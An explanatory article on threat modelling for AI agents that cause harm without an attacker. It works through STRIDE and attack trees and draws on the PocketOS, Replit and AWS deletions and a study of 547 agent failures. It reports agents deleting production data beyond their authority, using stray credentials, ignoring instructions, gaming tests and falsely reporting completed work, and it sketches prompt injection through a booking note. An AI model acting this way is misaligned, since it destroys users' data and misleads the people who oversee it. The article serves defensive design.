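# Threat modelling for AI agents that can cause damage without an attacker

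## What do threat modelling, attack surface and accident mean?

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out what can go wrong with a system, and what to do about it, before harm occurs. Software teams mostly do it at the design stage, when flaws are still easy to fix. The practice developed within computer security, and its best-known techniques start from an attacker who wants to steal, alter or destroy something.

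Damage can also come from an accident, which is an unplanned event that causes a loss and that no person intended. A loss is any outcome that the people responsible for a system want to prevent, such as the permanent deletion of customer data. Accidents have become more pressing for threat modellers since companies began to give real permissions to AI agents, which are language models that plan and act over several steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a cloud service. An agent with valid credentials can delete a database during a routine job for an honest user.

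### The four questions

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), Adam Shostack reduces threat modelling to four questions, whose wording he worked out between 2006 and 2014.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Teams usually answer with a data-flow diagram, which shows the main parts of a system, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends such a diagram as the minimum, with each arrow labelled with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to review the whole product, including old parts that are hard to change.

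Then the team asks, "What can go wrong?" Shostack worded the question plainly so that executives and engineers could both answer it and specialists would spend less time arguing over what counts as a threat.

The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four standard answers: reduce the risk, remove the feature that creates it, accept it, or pass it to someone else. Sometimes the useful result is a decision not to do something. In Shostack's example, a team drops the idea of collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up because the company would have to guard the pictures and would never use them again.

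To answer "Did we do a good job?", Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* tells teams to check that the diagram matches what they built, that they dealt properly with each threat, and that they have a good test to detect the problem. Over a longer period, a team can also look for less rework and fewer serious incidents.

None of the four questions mentions an attacker. Shostack writes that they apply to crossing a busy street as well as to making a corporate decision. Security engineers introduce the attacker through the techniques they use to answer "What can go wrong?"

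### Trust boundaries, attack surface, attack trees and STRIDE

A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts of a system that its designers trust to different degrees. Examples include the boundary between the public internet and a company's private network, and the one between an ordinary program and the core of the operating system. Engineers often draw trust boundaries as dashed red lines on the data-flow diagram. Microsoft explains that a call across a boundary often needs authentication (checking who is calling) and authorisation (checking whether the caller is allowed to do what it is trying to do), and that the system may have to check the incoming data or block it.

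The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *attack surface* entry, defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For a web shop, that includes the login form and the interface that delivery firms use. The blast radius is how much damage one wrong or hostile action can do. A system can have very few entry points and still have a large blast radius, and Microsoft lists reducing the attack surface and reducing the blast radius as separate design practices.

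In *Attack Trees* (1999), Bruce Schneier argued that security engineers needed a way to model threats, and he proposed the attack tree. The textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) quotes his definition, in which the attacker's goal is the root of the tree and the different ways of achieving it are the leaves. If the goal is to read someone's email, the leaves might include guessing the password, stealing an unlocked phone and bribing an administrator. Shostack + Associates now class the technique as deprecated because building a good tree takes substantial security expertise.

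STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, one for each letter. Each kind damages a property that the system should have. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) presented STRIDE in *The threats to our products* as a model for all Microsoft product teams to use during design.

| Category | Meaning | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authenticity |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity |
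| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not see it | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system so that valid users cannot use it | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions that one should not have | Authorisation |

To apply STRIDE, a team considers which of the six categories could affect each element of the data-flow diagram. Microsoft recommends the checklist to beginners, who might otherwise overlook a whole category, but warns that people using it can still miss important design flaws.

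### Safety and security

Engineers usually distinguish security, which deals with an intelligent adversary, from safety, which deals with unintended failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference using the example of a message sent from Alice to Bob.

Suppose the line is noisy and may corrupt a few characters. Alice uses a public formula called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) to compute a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), from her message *m*, and sends both to Bob. Bob receives a message *m′* and applies the same formula. If CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*, he knows something went wrong on the way.

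Suppose that Eve, an eavesdropper, can also change messages on the line. She replaces the message with her own, computes a new checksum for it and sends both. Bob's comparison succeeds, so he does not detect the change. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still alter the message, but she cannot produce the code for the altered version without the key.

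A checksum with a simple public formula is enough to detect random noise, but an attacker who changes the data can also recompute the checksum to match. Lin and colleagues base their general definitions on this difference in intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A system can have one without the other. For example, a self-driving car may drive well in normal conditions and still be open to remote hacking. The two also interact, since a hacker who takes over the car can make it crash.

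Not everyone uses intent to separate "safety" from "security". Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats malicious use as a safety issue, and that some researchers include resistance to attack in safety too. The intent-based definitions are therefore a proposal for clearer language, though they follow the older engineering meanings of the two words.

The Alice and Bob story also leaves out a case that is important for AI agents. Alice can have the right key, with no Eve on the line, and still send the wrong message by mistake. Both of Bob's checks succeed, because they test whether the message was changed on the way, not whether Alice should have sent it.

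### Accidents in security risk assessment

Security work covers accidents as well as attacks. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or by denial of service. The definition does not require an attacker, and the guide sorts the sources of threats into four types.

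| Threat source | What it covers | Examples | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers | Outsider, insider, competitor, nation-state | Capability, intent, targeting |
| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | User, administrator | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, through ageing, exhausted resources or unexpected operating conditions | Storage, cooling, operating system | Range of effects |
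| Environmental | Disasters and infrastructure failures outside the organisation's control | Fire, flood, power cut | Range of effects |

Different sources can cause the same event. In NIST's example, a server can go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure. For the last three types of source, which involve no adversary, assessors rate how far the effects reach, from minimal to sweeping.

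Like NIST, Cebula and Young (2010) list people's inadvertent actions alongside fraud, sabotage and theft in *A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks*, written at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They divide inadvertent actions by cause into mistakes, where a person knows the correct procedure but slips; errors, where the person doesn't know it; and omissions, where the person skips a known step, often in haste. Microsoft's *Appendix C*, a reference list of common threats, also has an entry for the "non-malicious person", with an uninformed employee as the example.

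So accidents were recognised, but they got less attention than attacks. NIST's catalogue of attacks fills several pages, while its list of representative events with no adversary has 18 entries, half of which are fires, floods, storms and an earthquake. The list does not include deleting the wrong data, but three entries cover other mistakes by authorised users or administrators: putting sensitive information on a system not cleared for it, exposing it by mishandling, and setting privileges wrongly.

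An AI agent also doesn't fit the four types well. The accidental type covers people, and the structural type covers software that stops working properly. An agent is software, but it can use an administrator's permissions to run a command that works correctly and should never have been run. An assessor in 2012 had little reason to plan for software that could do this.

Threat modelling narrows to attackers mainly because of the methods that design teams use day to day. Microsoft calls thinking like an attacker the most important and difficult part of threat modelling, and says that a well-written threat identifies the threat actor who exploits the vulnerability. Its Threat Modeling Tool documentation defines tampering as the *malicious* modification of data. Shostack + Associates go further and explain "what can go wrong" as the impact of successful attacks by malicious actors, which is much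 narrower than Shostack's own account of the question.

Security teams focus on attackers because attackers adapt. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the way an adversary responds to a safeguard by waiting, choosing a less protected target or switching to another method. A failing disk does not adapt. Defenders who plan only for accidental failures will lose to an opponent who studies their plans, so security teams train themselves to imagine what an opponent would do. Threat modelling can also cover failures that no attacker caused. For example, Microsoft's questions for designers include what happens if a component that the system relies on becomes unavailable, whatever the cause.

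### From suggesting to executing

A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a program that reads the text, picks out any request to use a tool, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. A single user request can set off dozens of these cycles.

When a chat assistant suggests a wrong command, an engineer who knows which machine she is working on can reject it before typing it into her terminal, although she may be careless and miss the mistake. If an agent runs without approvals, the surrounding program executes the command immediately without anyone checking it first. The command runs with whatever permissions the agent already has, and the next step starts from the result. If the model has misread the situation, it may issue several more commands based on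 the same misreading before anyone looks at the screen, and agents have already destroyed live data in this way.

The model can write the same mistaken command in both cases, but the command now takes effect without a second decision. Some effects, such as the deletion of the only copy of a file, are permanent.

### An invented example: the maintenance agent

The following case is invented. A small company sells booking software to hotels and uses an AI agent for routine database maintenance. The set-up has five parts:

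- **A shell.** The agent can run commands on one of the company's servers.
- **One broad cloud token.** A token is a string of characters that a cloud provider accepts as proof of identity, much like a password. This one lets its holder create, change and delete anything in the company's cloud account.
- **A staging database.** Staging is the test copy of the service. Its database contains made-up bookings, and engineers rebuild it often.
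- **A production database.** Production is the live copy that customers use. Its database contains the hotels' real bookings.
- **Backups on the production volume.** A volume is a virtual disk that the company rents from the cloud provider. Every night a script copies the production database, and the copies sit on the same volume as the database itself.

The company's engineers give the agent its tasks in ordinary English. Its standing instructions, also in English, are to work on staging unless an engineer names production. It runs commands without waiting for approval. The engineers are honest, and no outsider has access to the agent, the server or the token. A typical request is to free space for the staging database, whose disk has filled up overnight.

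## What damage have AI agents done with no attacker involved?

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. Nobody had attacked PocketOS. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account of the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, responded with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

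### How PocketOS lost its database

Crane describes this chain of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details for a service.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. It needed a credential to do so, and it found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
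3. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token also gave its holder the power to delete production volumes, which Crane did not know.
4. The agent sent a single deletion call to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. The API ran the deletion without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume's backups sat on the volume itself and disappeared with it. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

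The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

No component had malfunctioned. The token was valid, and Abdelwahab writes that the API handled the call as it would one from an automated deployment script. Crane found a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

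The loss depended on several conditions holding at once. If the token had only worked for domains, the deletion call would have failed. A delay before deletion would have given Crane time to cancel. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the web page where they manage their services, already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that disappeared on 13 April, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer and quoted the API documentation's warning that deletion was permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API after the PocketOS case.

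The invented maintenance agent also has a broad token, no approval step and backups on the production volume.

### Where the accounts differ

Two reports of the agent's task fit poorly with the accounts of two people involved. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, in *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, says that the developer gave the model access to production. But Crane says the work was in staging, and Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The agent did have access to production, but apparently because of a stray token that was more powerful than its owner realised.

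Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that customers cannot limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, including a token for a single project that the customer can restrict to one environment. He says Crane's token covered the whole account and concedes that Railway's design made that kind the easiest to create by mistake.

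A narrower token might not have prevented the database's deletion. Abdelwahab describes permissions as granular only for outside applications that act on a customer's behalf, and he does not mention an ordinary token limited to managing domains. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, even a token restricted to production would have let its holder delete the production volume.

Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS got back. When Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, and PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup with large gaps. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database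 gets their data* (2026) quotes his message and describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data. Techzine's version matches the situation before 27 April, so the later accounts are probably right, although the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Nothing in Crane's post suggests that he knew about them. These backups may not help after every kind of deletion. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database by running a command inside it asked for the same help as PocketOS. Railway replied that the two cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway has a safeguard for.

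The public has only Crane's account and the agent's. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane points to Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands that would damage production, and says his project also had its own safety rules. Cursor could help explain why neither the guardrails nor the rules stopped the call.

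### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments or read Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a written confession, and many news reports repeated it.

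A language model answers a question like Crane's as it answers any other, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. That conversation would have included the project's rules, the deletion call and Crane's demand for an explanation. An apology that linked the deletion to broken rules was a likely continuation, whatever had led the model to produce the call. The model could reread the earlier text, but it had no record of the computation that produced the call. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

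Some of the agent's confession can be checked against a full log, which would show whether it opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. Its claim that it "guessed" is harder to confirm, unless it wrote something similar before it sent the call.

The confession also overstates the rules. The rule it quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is arguably worse, as the agent wrote, but it is not a git command. The confession also barely addresses the token's permissions or the location of the backups, which made the agent's bad guess much more harmful.

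Other agents have given plainly false explanations. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that skipped a step and then said it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have. Another agent caused a crash and produced a false history of code changes to explain it.

### Replit and Amazon Web Services

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing AI, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. According to Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared the freeze in writing and told the agent always to ask first. Bytebase concludes that the database itself should block such commands, but it sells database tools and has an interest in that conclusion. The case is clearer than PocketOS in one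 respect, because Lemkin's instruction covered exactly what the agent did, and the agent still ran a command it had permission to run.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) cites a press report that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had at least two outages linked to its own AI coding tools, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. In one of them, the report said, an agent troubleshooting a problem chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment. The system that customers use to analyse their costs was down for about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that the AI was at fault and attributes the outage to user error.

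Both descriptions could be accurate. If an engineer gave the agent wider permissions than it needed, that was a human mistake. If the agent then deleted a working environment to solve a smaller problem, it also made a bad choice, and correcting the permissions would not improve its later choices. Amazon offers Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the engineer's mistake. "User error" also fits existing risk categories more easily, since NIST's accidental threat source covers mistakes by people. A threat modeller would want to record the excess permissions and the agent's command as separate causes, because they have different remedies.

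### How two researchers identified 547 failures

These cases became known because they were dramatic or involved a well-known company. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for a broader collection on GitHub, a website where developers share code and report problems in public posts called issues. They wanted failures that caused unintended harm during ordinary work, so they left out attacks and deliberate misuse. This also excludes cases where agents broke into other organisations' systems, which are a separate question.

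The study began with 19 AI systems and dropped six agent frameworks, whose issues were mostly about interface bugs and local set-up. The other 13 included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Code Llama, a coding model from Meta. Together they had 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on which issues might describe a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people then read those, removed installation mistakes, feature requests and bugs with no wider effect, and confirmed 547 as safety failures.

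Al Hasan and Biswas then labelled each failure. They started with a list of failure types drawn from 185 research papers, which they had selected after screening 68,816. The first author then read 118 of the GitHub issues closely and added types that the papers had not covered. The labels for each issue covered what the user wanted, what the agent did, how bad the result was and what seemed to have contributed to it. An issue could have more than one failure type.

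Two more annotators practised on 100 issues with the scheme, and then labelled test sets of 30 and 39 issues independently. Al Hasan and Biswas compared their labels with the first author's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The results were 0.93 and 1.00, so the annotators had learned to use the scheme as the first author did. These figures don't measure whether the original reports were true. The three then labelled the remaining issues and settled disagreements by discussion.

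The final scheme has 33 types of risk. The table gives the most frequent ones and some others that are relevant here.

| Failure type | What it covers | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignoring an explicit instruction from the user | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleting data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorisation bypass | Getting around access controls, blocked commands or other limits on permission | 100 | 18.3% |
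| Contextual forgetting | Losing track of the state of the work or of earlier limits | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Claiming an action with no evidence that it happened | 86 | 15.7% |
| Secrets leakage | Exposing passwords, keys or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |
| Resource overprovisioning | Renting much more computing capacity than the task needs | 2 | 0.4% |

The shares overlap because a case can have more than one label. "Deception" describes what the agent wrote, and Al Hasan and Biswas stress that they make no claim about the agent's intent.

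One of the leaks began much like the PocketOS case. A user asked an agent to debug part of a program that was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials when it could have asked for a test token. It found secrets in a settings file and put them into a command, which sent them to an outside service's logs.

Agents also broke clear instructions during simple jobs. One developer told an agent to add new code to a live service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service would not start. It then falsely reported that it had reversed the change. In another incident, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work.

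None of the 185 papers covered destructive operations or authorisation bypasses. Al Hasan and Biswas warn against comparing paper counts directly with incident counts, but the gap suggests that researchers had paid little attention to these failures in coding agents. Much of the earlier work that Al Hasan and Biswas discuss tested whether someone could trick or persuade a model into causing harm.

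### How severe were the failures?

Al Hasan and Biswas scored each incident from 1 to 5 on a scale that accounts for both the damage and the work needed to repair it. The scale was inspired by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate harm that nobody can reverse | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |
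| 4, high | Severe harm that people can repair with a lot of manual work | Inventing a history of code changes to hide errors |
| 3, medium | Damage that is easy to overlook | Disabling security checks so that tests pass |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Rewriting code for no good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | No immediate effect on operations |

Of the 547 incidents, 150 were rated critical and 176 high, together nearly 60%. The most common consequence was system degradation, such as crashes and broken configurations, which occurred in 411 incidents. Data loss occurred in 170, security breaches in 101 and financial loss in 48.

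Some incidents rated critical are smaller than the PocketOS disaster. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services on Microsoft Azure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated several other services, without warning the developer about the price. Six months later the developer discovered a bill of $2,400 for a set-up that should have cost about $30. The charges had built up slowly, so a spending alert could have limited them. In another incident rated critical, a user lost weeks of work in a day.

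Over 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Bug fixing accounted for 77 destructive operations and setup for 65, which add up to more than the total of 134, presumably because some incidents involved both. Among bug-fixing failures, 65.1% were high or critical, compared with 68.4% for setup. More than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation scored 3 or below.

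Al Hasan and Biswas link this pattern to write access, the permission to change files and settings. This is plausible because an agent with read-only access has few ways to delete files. But the study cannot separate the effect of write access from differences in use and reporting. Developers may use agents more for bug fixing than for documentation, and they may be more likely to report a wiped folder than a poor explanation.

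Its findings on causes are more tentative. The most common label, applied to 244 incidents, was a failure to give the user's instructions enough priority. Public reports rarely include a full record of the agent's steps, so the annotators often had to infer the cause from the user's description. Al Hasan and Biswas also quote some agents' own explanations as evidence, such as one agent's admission that it had commented out code as a shortcut. These explanations have the same weakness as the PocketOS confession. The researchers also tried to separate faults in the model from faults in the surrounding program, but they checked only 15 incidents and call the result preliminary.

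### What the incident counts leave out

The 547 reports are self-selected, because someone had to notice each failure, blame the agent and write about it in public. They therefore leave out losses that nobody noticed and incidents that companies dealt with in private. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that this selection favours severe and visible failures, so the 60% figure does not mean that most agent mistakes are severe.

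Coverage of products is uneven too. Al Hasan and Biswas cite example GitHub issues only from Claude Code's page, and they attribute this concentration to the tool's popularity and active public tracker. A product that takes complaints by email would hardly appear in the data, so a buyer could infer nothing about its safety from its absence.

The largest gap in these data is the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, because GitHub users do not file issues about them. Estimating how often an agent causes damage requires both the number of failures and the number of times people used the agent. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 of 16,586 issues as safety failures, but that 3.3% is a share of issues, not of sessions. The risk per session could be far lower, and these data give no way to calculate it. Controlled tests can count successes as well as failures, although they have other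 problems.

Even without a precise accident rate, incident reports can show which kinds of accident are possible, such as agents searching for credentials, ignoring written limits and deleting things during repairs. A team would need that rate to judge whether the convenience of giving an agent a production token is worth the risk.

Cyera, a data-security company, published a larger survey by Halamish and Tokarev. They collected 7,246 reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and counted 188 in which an autonomous system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker. The basis of this vendor's count is unclear, because Halamish and Tokarev also describe the 188 as cases involving corporate production environments, and the incidents in their three categories add up to 218. Some of the incidents involve robotaxis, which are very different from an agent with shell access.

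## What does an attack-centred threat model miss?

The invented maintenance agent could cause the same kind of accident that PocketOS suffered. Suppose an engineer asks it to free space for the staging database. The agent lists the volumes in the company's cloud account, finds a large one with an unclear name, mistakes it for an old copy of staging and deletes it with the cloud token. The volume held the production database and every backup, so the hotels' bookings are lost.

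A team that reviewed the system a month earlier, using STRIDE and an attack tree, would have found several weaknesses but probably not this sequence of events.

### STRIDE applied to the maintenance agent

Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs every STRIDE category with a security control, such as authentication for spoofing and authorisation for elevation of privilege. This makes STRIDE quick to use. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* explains that a team that has categorised its threats should know how to mitigate them, although the categories overlap considerably.

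The table applies STRIDE to the maintenance agent. The last column gives the effect of each control on the mistaken deletion.

| Category | What the team finds | Suggested control | Does it stop the mistaken deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A thief who copies the cloud token can pose as the agent | Store the token securely and replace it often | No. The agent uses its own valid token |
| Tampering | An intruder on the server can alter the agent's instructions or the hotels' bookings | Limit who can edit them, and check for unexpected changes | No, unless the limits also apply to the agent |
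| Repudiation | The cloud log shows only the token, so an engineer can deny having requested a command | Record who made each request | No, but it helps the company work out what happened |
| Information disclosure | Anyone who gets into the server can read the token and use it to reach guests' details | Encrypt the data and limit who can read it | No |
| Denial of service | An attacker who deletes the production volume takes the service offline and destroys the backups too | Keep backups in a separate account | No, but the company can restore the bookings |
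| Elevation of privilege | An engineer who should work only on staging can reach production through the agent | Give the agent a token that works only on staging | Yes, for jobs that need only staging |

Most of these controls keep other people from using the agent's permissions. They are worth having, but they don't stop the agent from using those permissions to delete the wrong volume. Separate backups and a staging-only token do help, because they limit what a deletion can destroy, whether an attacker or the agent orders it.

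Published STRIDE analyses of language-model systems also focus on attacks. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) draws on a full STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant, in which the threats fell into three groups: conventional attacks on the infrastructure, attacks on the model, and manipulation of the model through its prompts or context. None of these groups covers mistakes the assistant makes in handling an honest request.

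*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, comes closer. It analyses an agent that books flights for a company's employees. Its STRIDE list treats the agent as a possible source of harm, and includes the risk that the agent has access to more data than it needs. Ordinary mistakes appear only later, outside that list. They include an agent that books a flight to the wrong San Jose, and colleagues in different countries who write dates in different orders.

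### An attack tree for the same database

Schneier's *Attack Trees* also explains how to calculate with a tree. The branches under an OR node are alternatives, while an attacker needs every branch under an AND node. A team can put a cost on each leaf and work upwards:

cost(OR) = the cost of its cheapest branch

cost(AND) = the sum of the costs of its branches

Here is a tree for the booking company, with invented prices.

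- **Goal: attacker deletes the production database** (OR)
  - Use a stolen token (AND): $20,000
    - Break into the server and copy the token: $20,000
    - Send the deletion call: $0
  - Trick the agent (AND): $1,000
    - Hide an instruction in a booking note that the agent will read: $1,000
    - Wait for the agent to follow it: $0
  - Bribe an engineer to request the deletion: $50,000

The cheapest route to the goal is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, and it costs $1,000. Based on the tree, the company has good reason to deal with this route first, because stopping the agent from reading booking notes would remove the branch and raise the cost of the goal to $20,000.

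The chance of the mistaken deletion has not changed. The engineer made an honest request, and nobody stole a token or hid an instruction. The attack tree has no branch for these events because they are not a way for an attacker to reach a goal. The deletion call appears in the tree only as something an attacker sends.

The team could try adding a leaf for "agent deletes the database by mistake", but it would first have to reword the goal as "the production database is lost", since a mistake involves no attacker. The prices would then stop making sense, because no attacker has to spend money for a mistake to happen. The new leaf would cost $0, and so would the goal, however much the company spent on defences. The new diagram would be closer to a fault tree, which safety engineers build from a failure instead of an attacker's goal.

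### Why both methods overlook the accident

These gaps come from the way the methods work, so a more careful team using them the same way would probably miss the accident too.

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal. STRIDE starts with the parts of the system, but teams often then consider what an attacker could do to each one. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the software company's guide for its own engineers, tells them to take an attacker's perspective when they define threats. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says that threat modelling has always focused on motivated adversaries, although it now advises teams to consider accidental misuse of AI too. A thief might want the guests' details, and an extortionist might threaten to delete the bookings. A team looking for attackers has little reason to examine a staging clean-up, because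 nobody wants it to go wrong.

Research has a similar bias. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews security work on coding agents and places only one paper in its category for unrequested actions during harmless tasks.

The deletion call also passes every check at the trust boundary between the company's server and the cloud provider. The token is genuine and has permission to delete volumes. The mistake happened earlier, when the model read a list of volumes and wrote the wrong command. No trust boundary separates those two steps. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, treats flows across trust boundaries as potential attack paths and assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure. For the maintenance agent, that assumption would exclude the step that went wrong. According to Microsoft,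 many teams see more failures between components, where designers have assumed controls without enforcing them, than at the obvious boundaries.

Teams then judge how likely an attack is from the attacker's capability and intent. NIST's assessors rate both for any adversary, and Schneier advises teams to consider an attacker's skill, access, money and attitude to risk. The maintenance agent is highly capable but has no ill intent, so this method would rank it low. Similar volume names, requests that do not identify the disk, and frequent clean-up jobs make the accident more likely, but an attacker's profile includes none of these factors.

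Finally, access controls check who is acting and what they are allowed to do, but not whether the action is appropriate for the job. They wouldn't block the mistaken deletion, because the agent's credentials permit it, even though the engineer's request didn't authorise it explicitly or by implication.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses *A* to define an overeager action as one that the request did not authorise and that either changes something or reads sensitive data. The cloud provider can work out *P* from the token's settings, but it cannot work out *A* because it never sees the engineer's request.

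### The failure modes it misses

The same gaps affect other failures that need no attacker. The table lists nine, with an example of each from the booking company.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong environment | An engineer asks for a new column in the staging database, and the agent adds it to production. |
| Scope inferred too widely | An engineer asks the agent to clear out old logs, and it also deletes the invoices in the same folder. |
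| Improvised workaround after an obstacle | The staging password fails, so the agent uses the cloud token to replace the whole database. |
| Stale context | The agent deletes a volume that was unused that morning, but an engineer has since put it back into service. |
| Omitted step | The agent upgrades the database without first making the backup that the procedure requires. |
| False report of completion | The agent reports that last night's backup worked, but the file is empty. |
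| Runaway spending | A job keeps failing, and the agent rents a larger server for each new attempt. |
| Harmful interaction of parts that each work as designed | The nightly script puts backups on the production volume, and the provider's deletion command erases everything on a volume. |
| User overreliance | An engineer approves a deletion without reading it because the last fifty requests were fine. |

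An accident can combine several of these. In the mistaken deletion, the agent acted on the wrong environment, and the location of the backups made the loss permanent.

#### Wrong environment and scope

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. In another, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared repository. Anthropic attributes both incidents to the model taking initiative in a way the user had not intended.

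Qu and colleagues give an example of agents inferring too wide a scope for a task. They asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, was the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest, but three of the four deleted .env.old. Its name suggests an out-of-date file, so a hurried person might have made the same mistake.

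*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the fault is less clear. Four agents were asked to move an old database to a new structure and reuse the existing configuration. All four opened a settings file that contained live credentials and copied them into their output or the record of the run. The instruction to reuse the configuration gave them some reason to open the file, but they didn't need to copy the credentials, because the script could have referred to them by a variable name.

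#### Obstacles and false reports

An agent that meets an obstacle has to work out what went wrong and find another way to do the job, and it can make new errors in the process. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports experiments in which tools developed faults during a task. Agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs, depending on conditions, and 6–26% of runs ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. Faults that returned partial data led to the most fabrication, up to 38%, whereas agents tended to report failure honestly when a tool refused outright.

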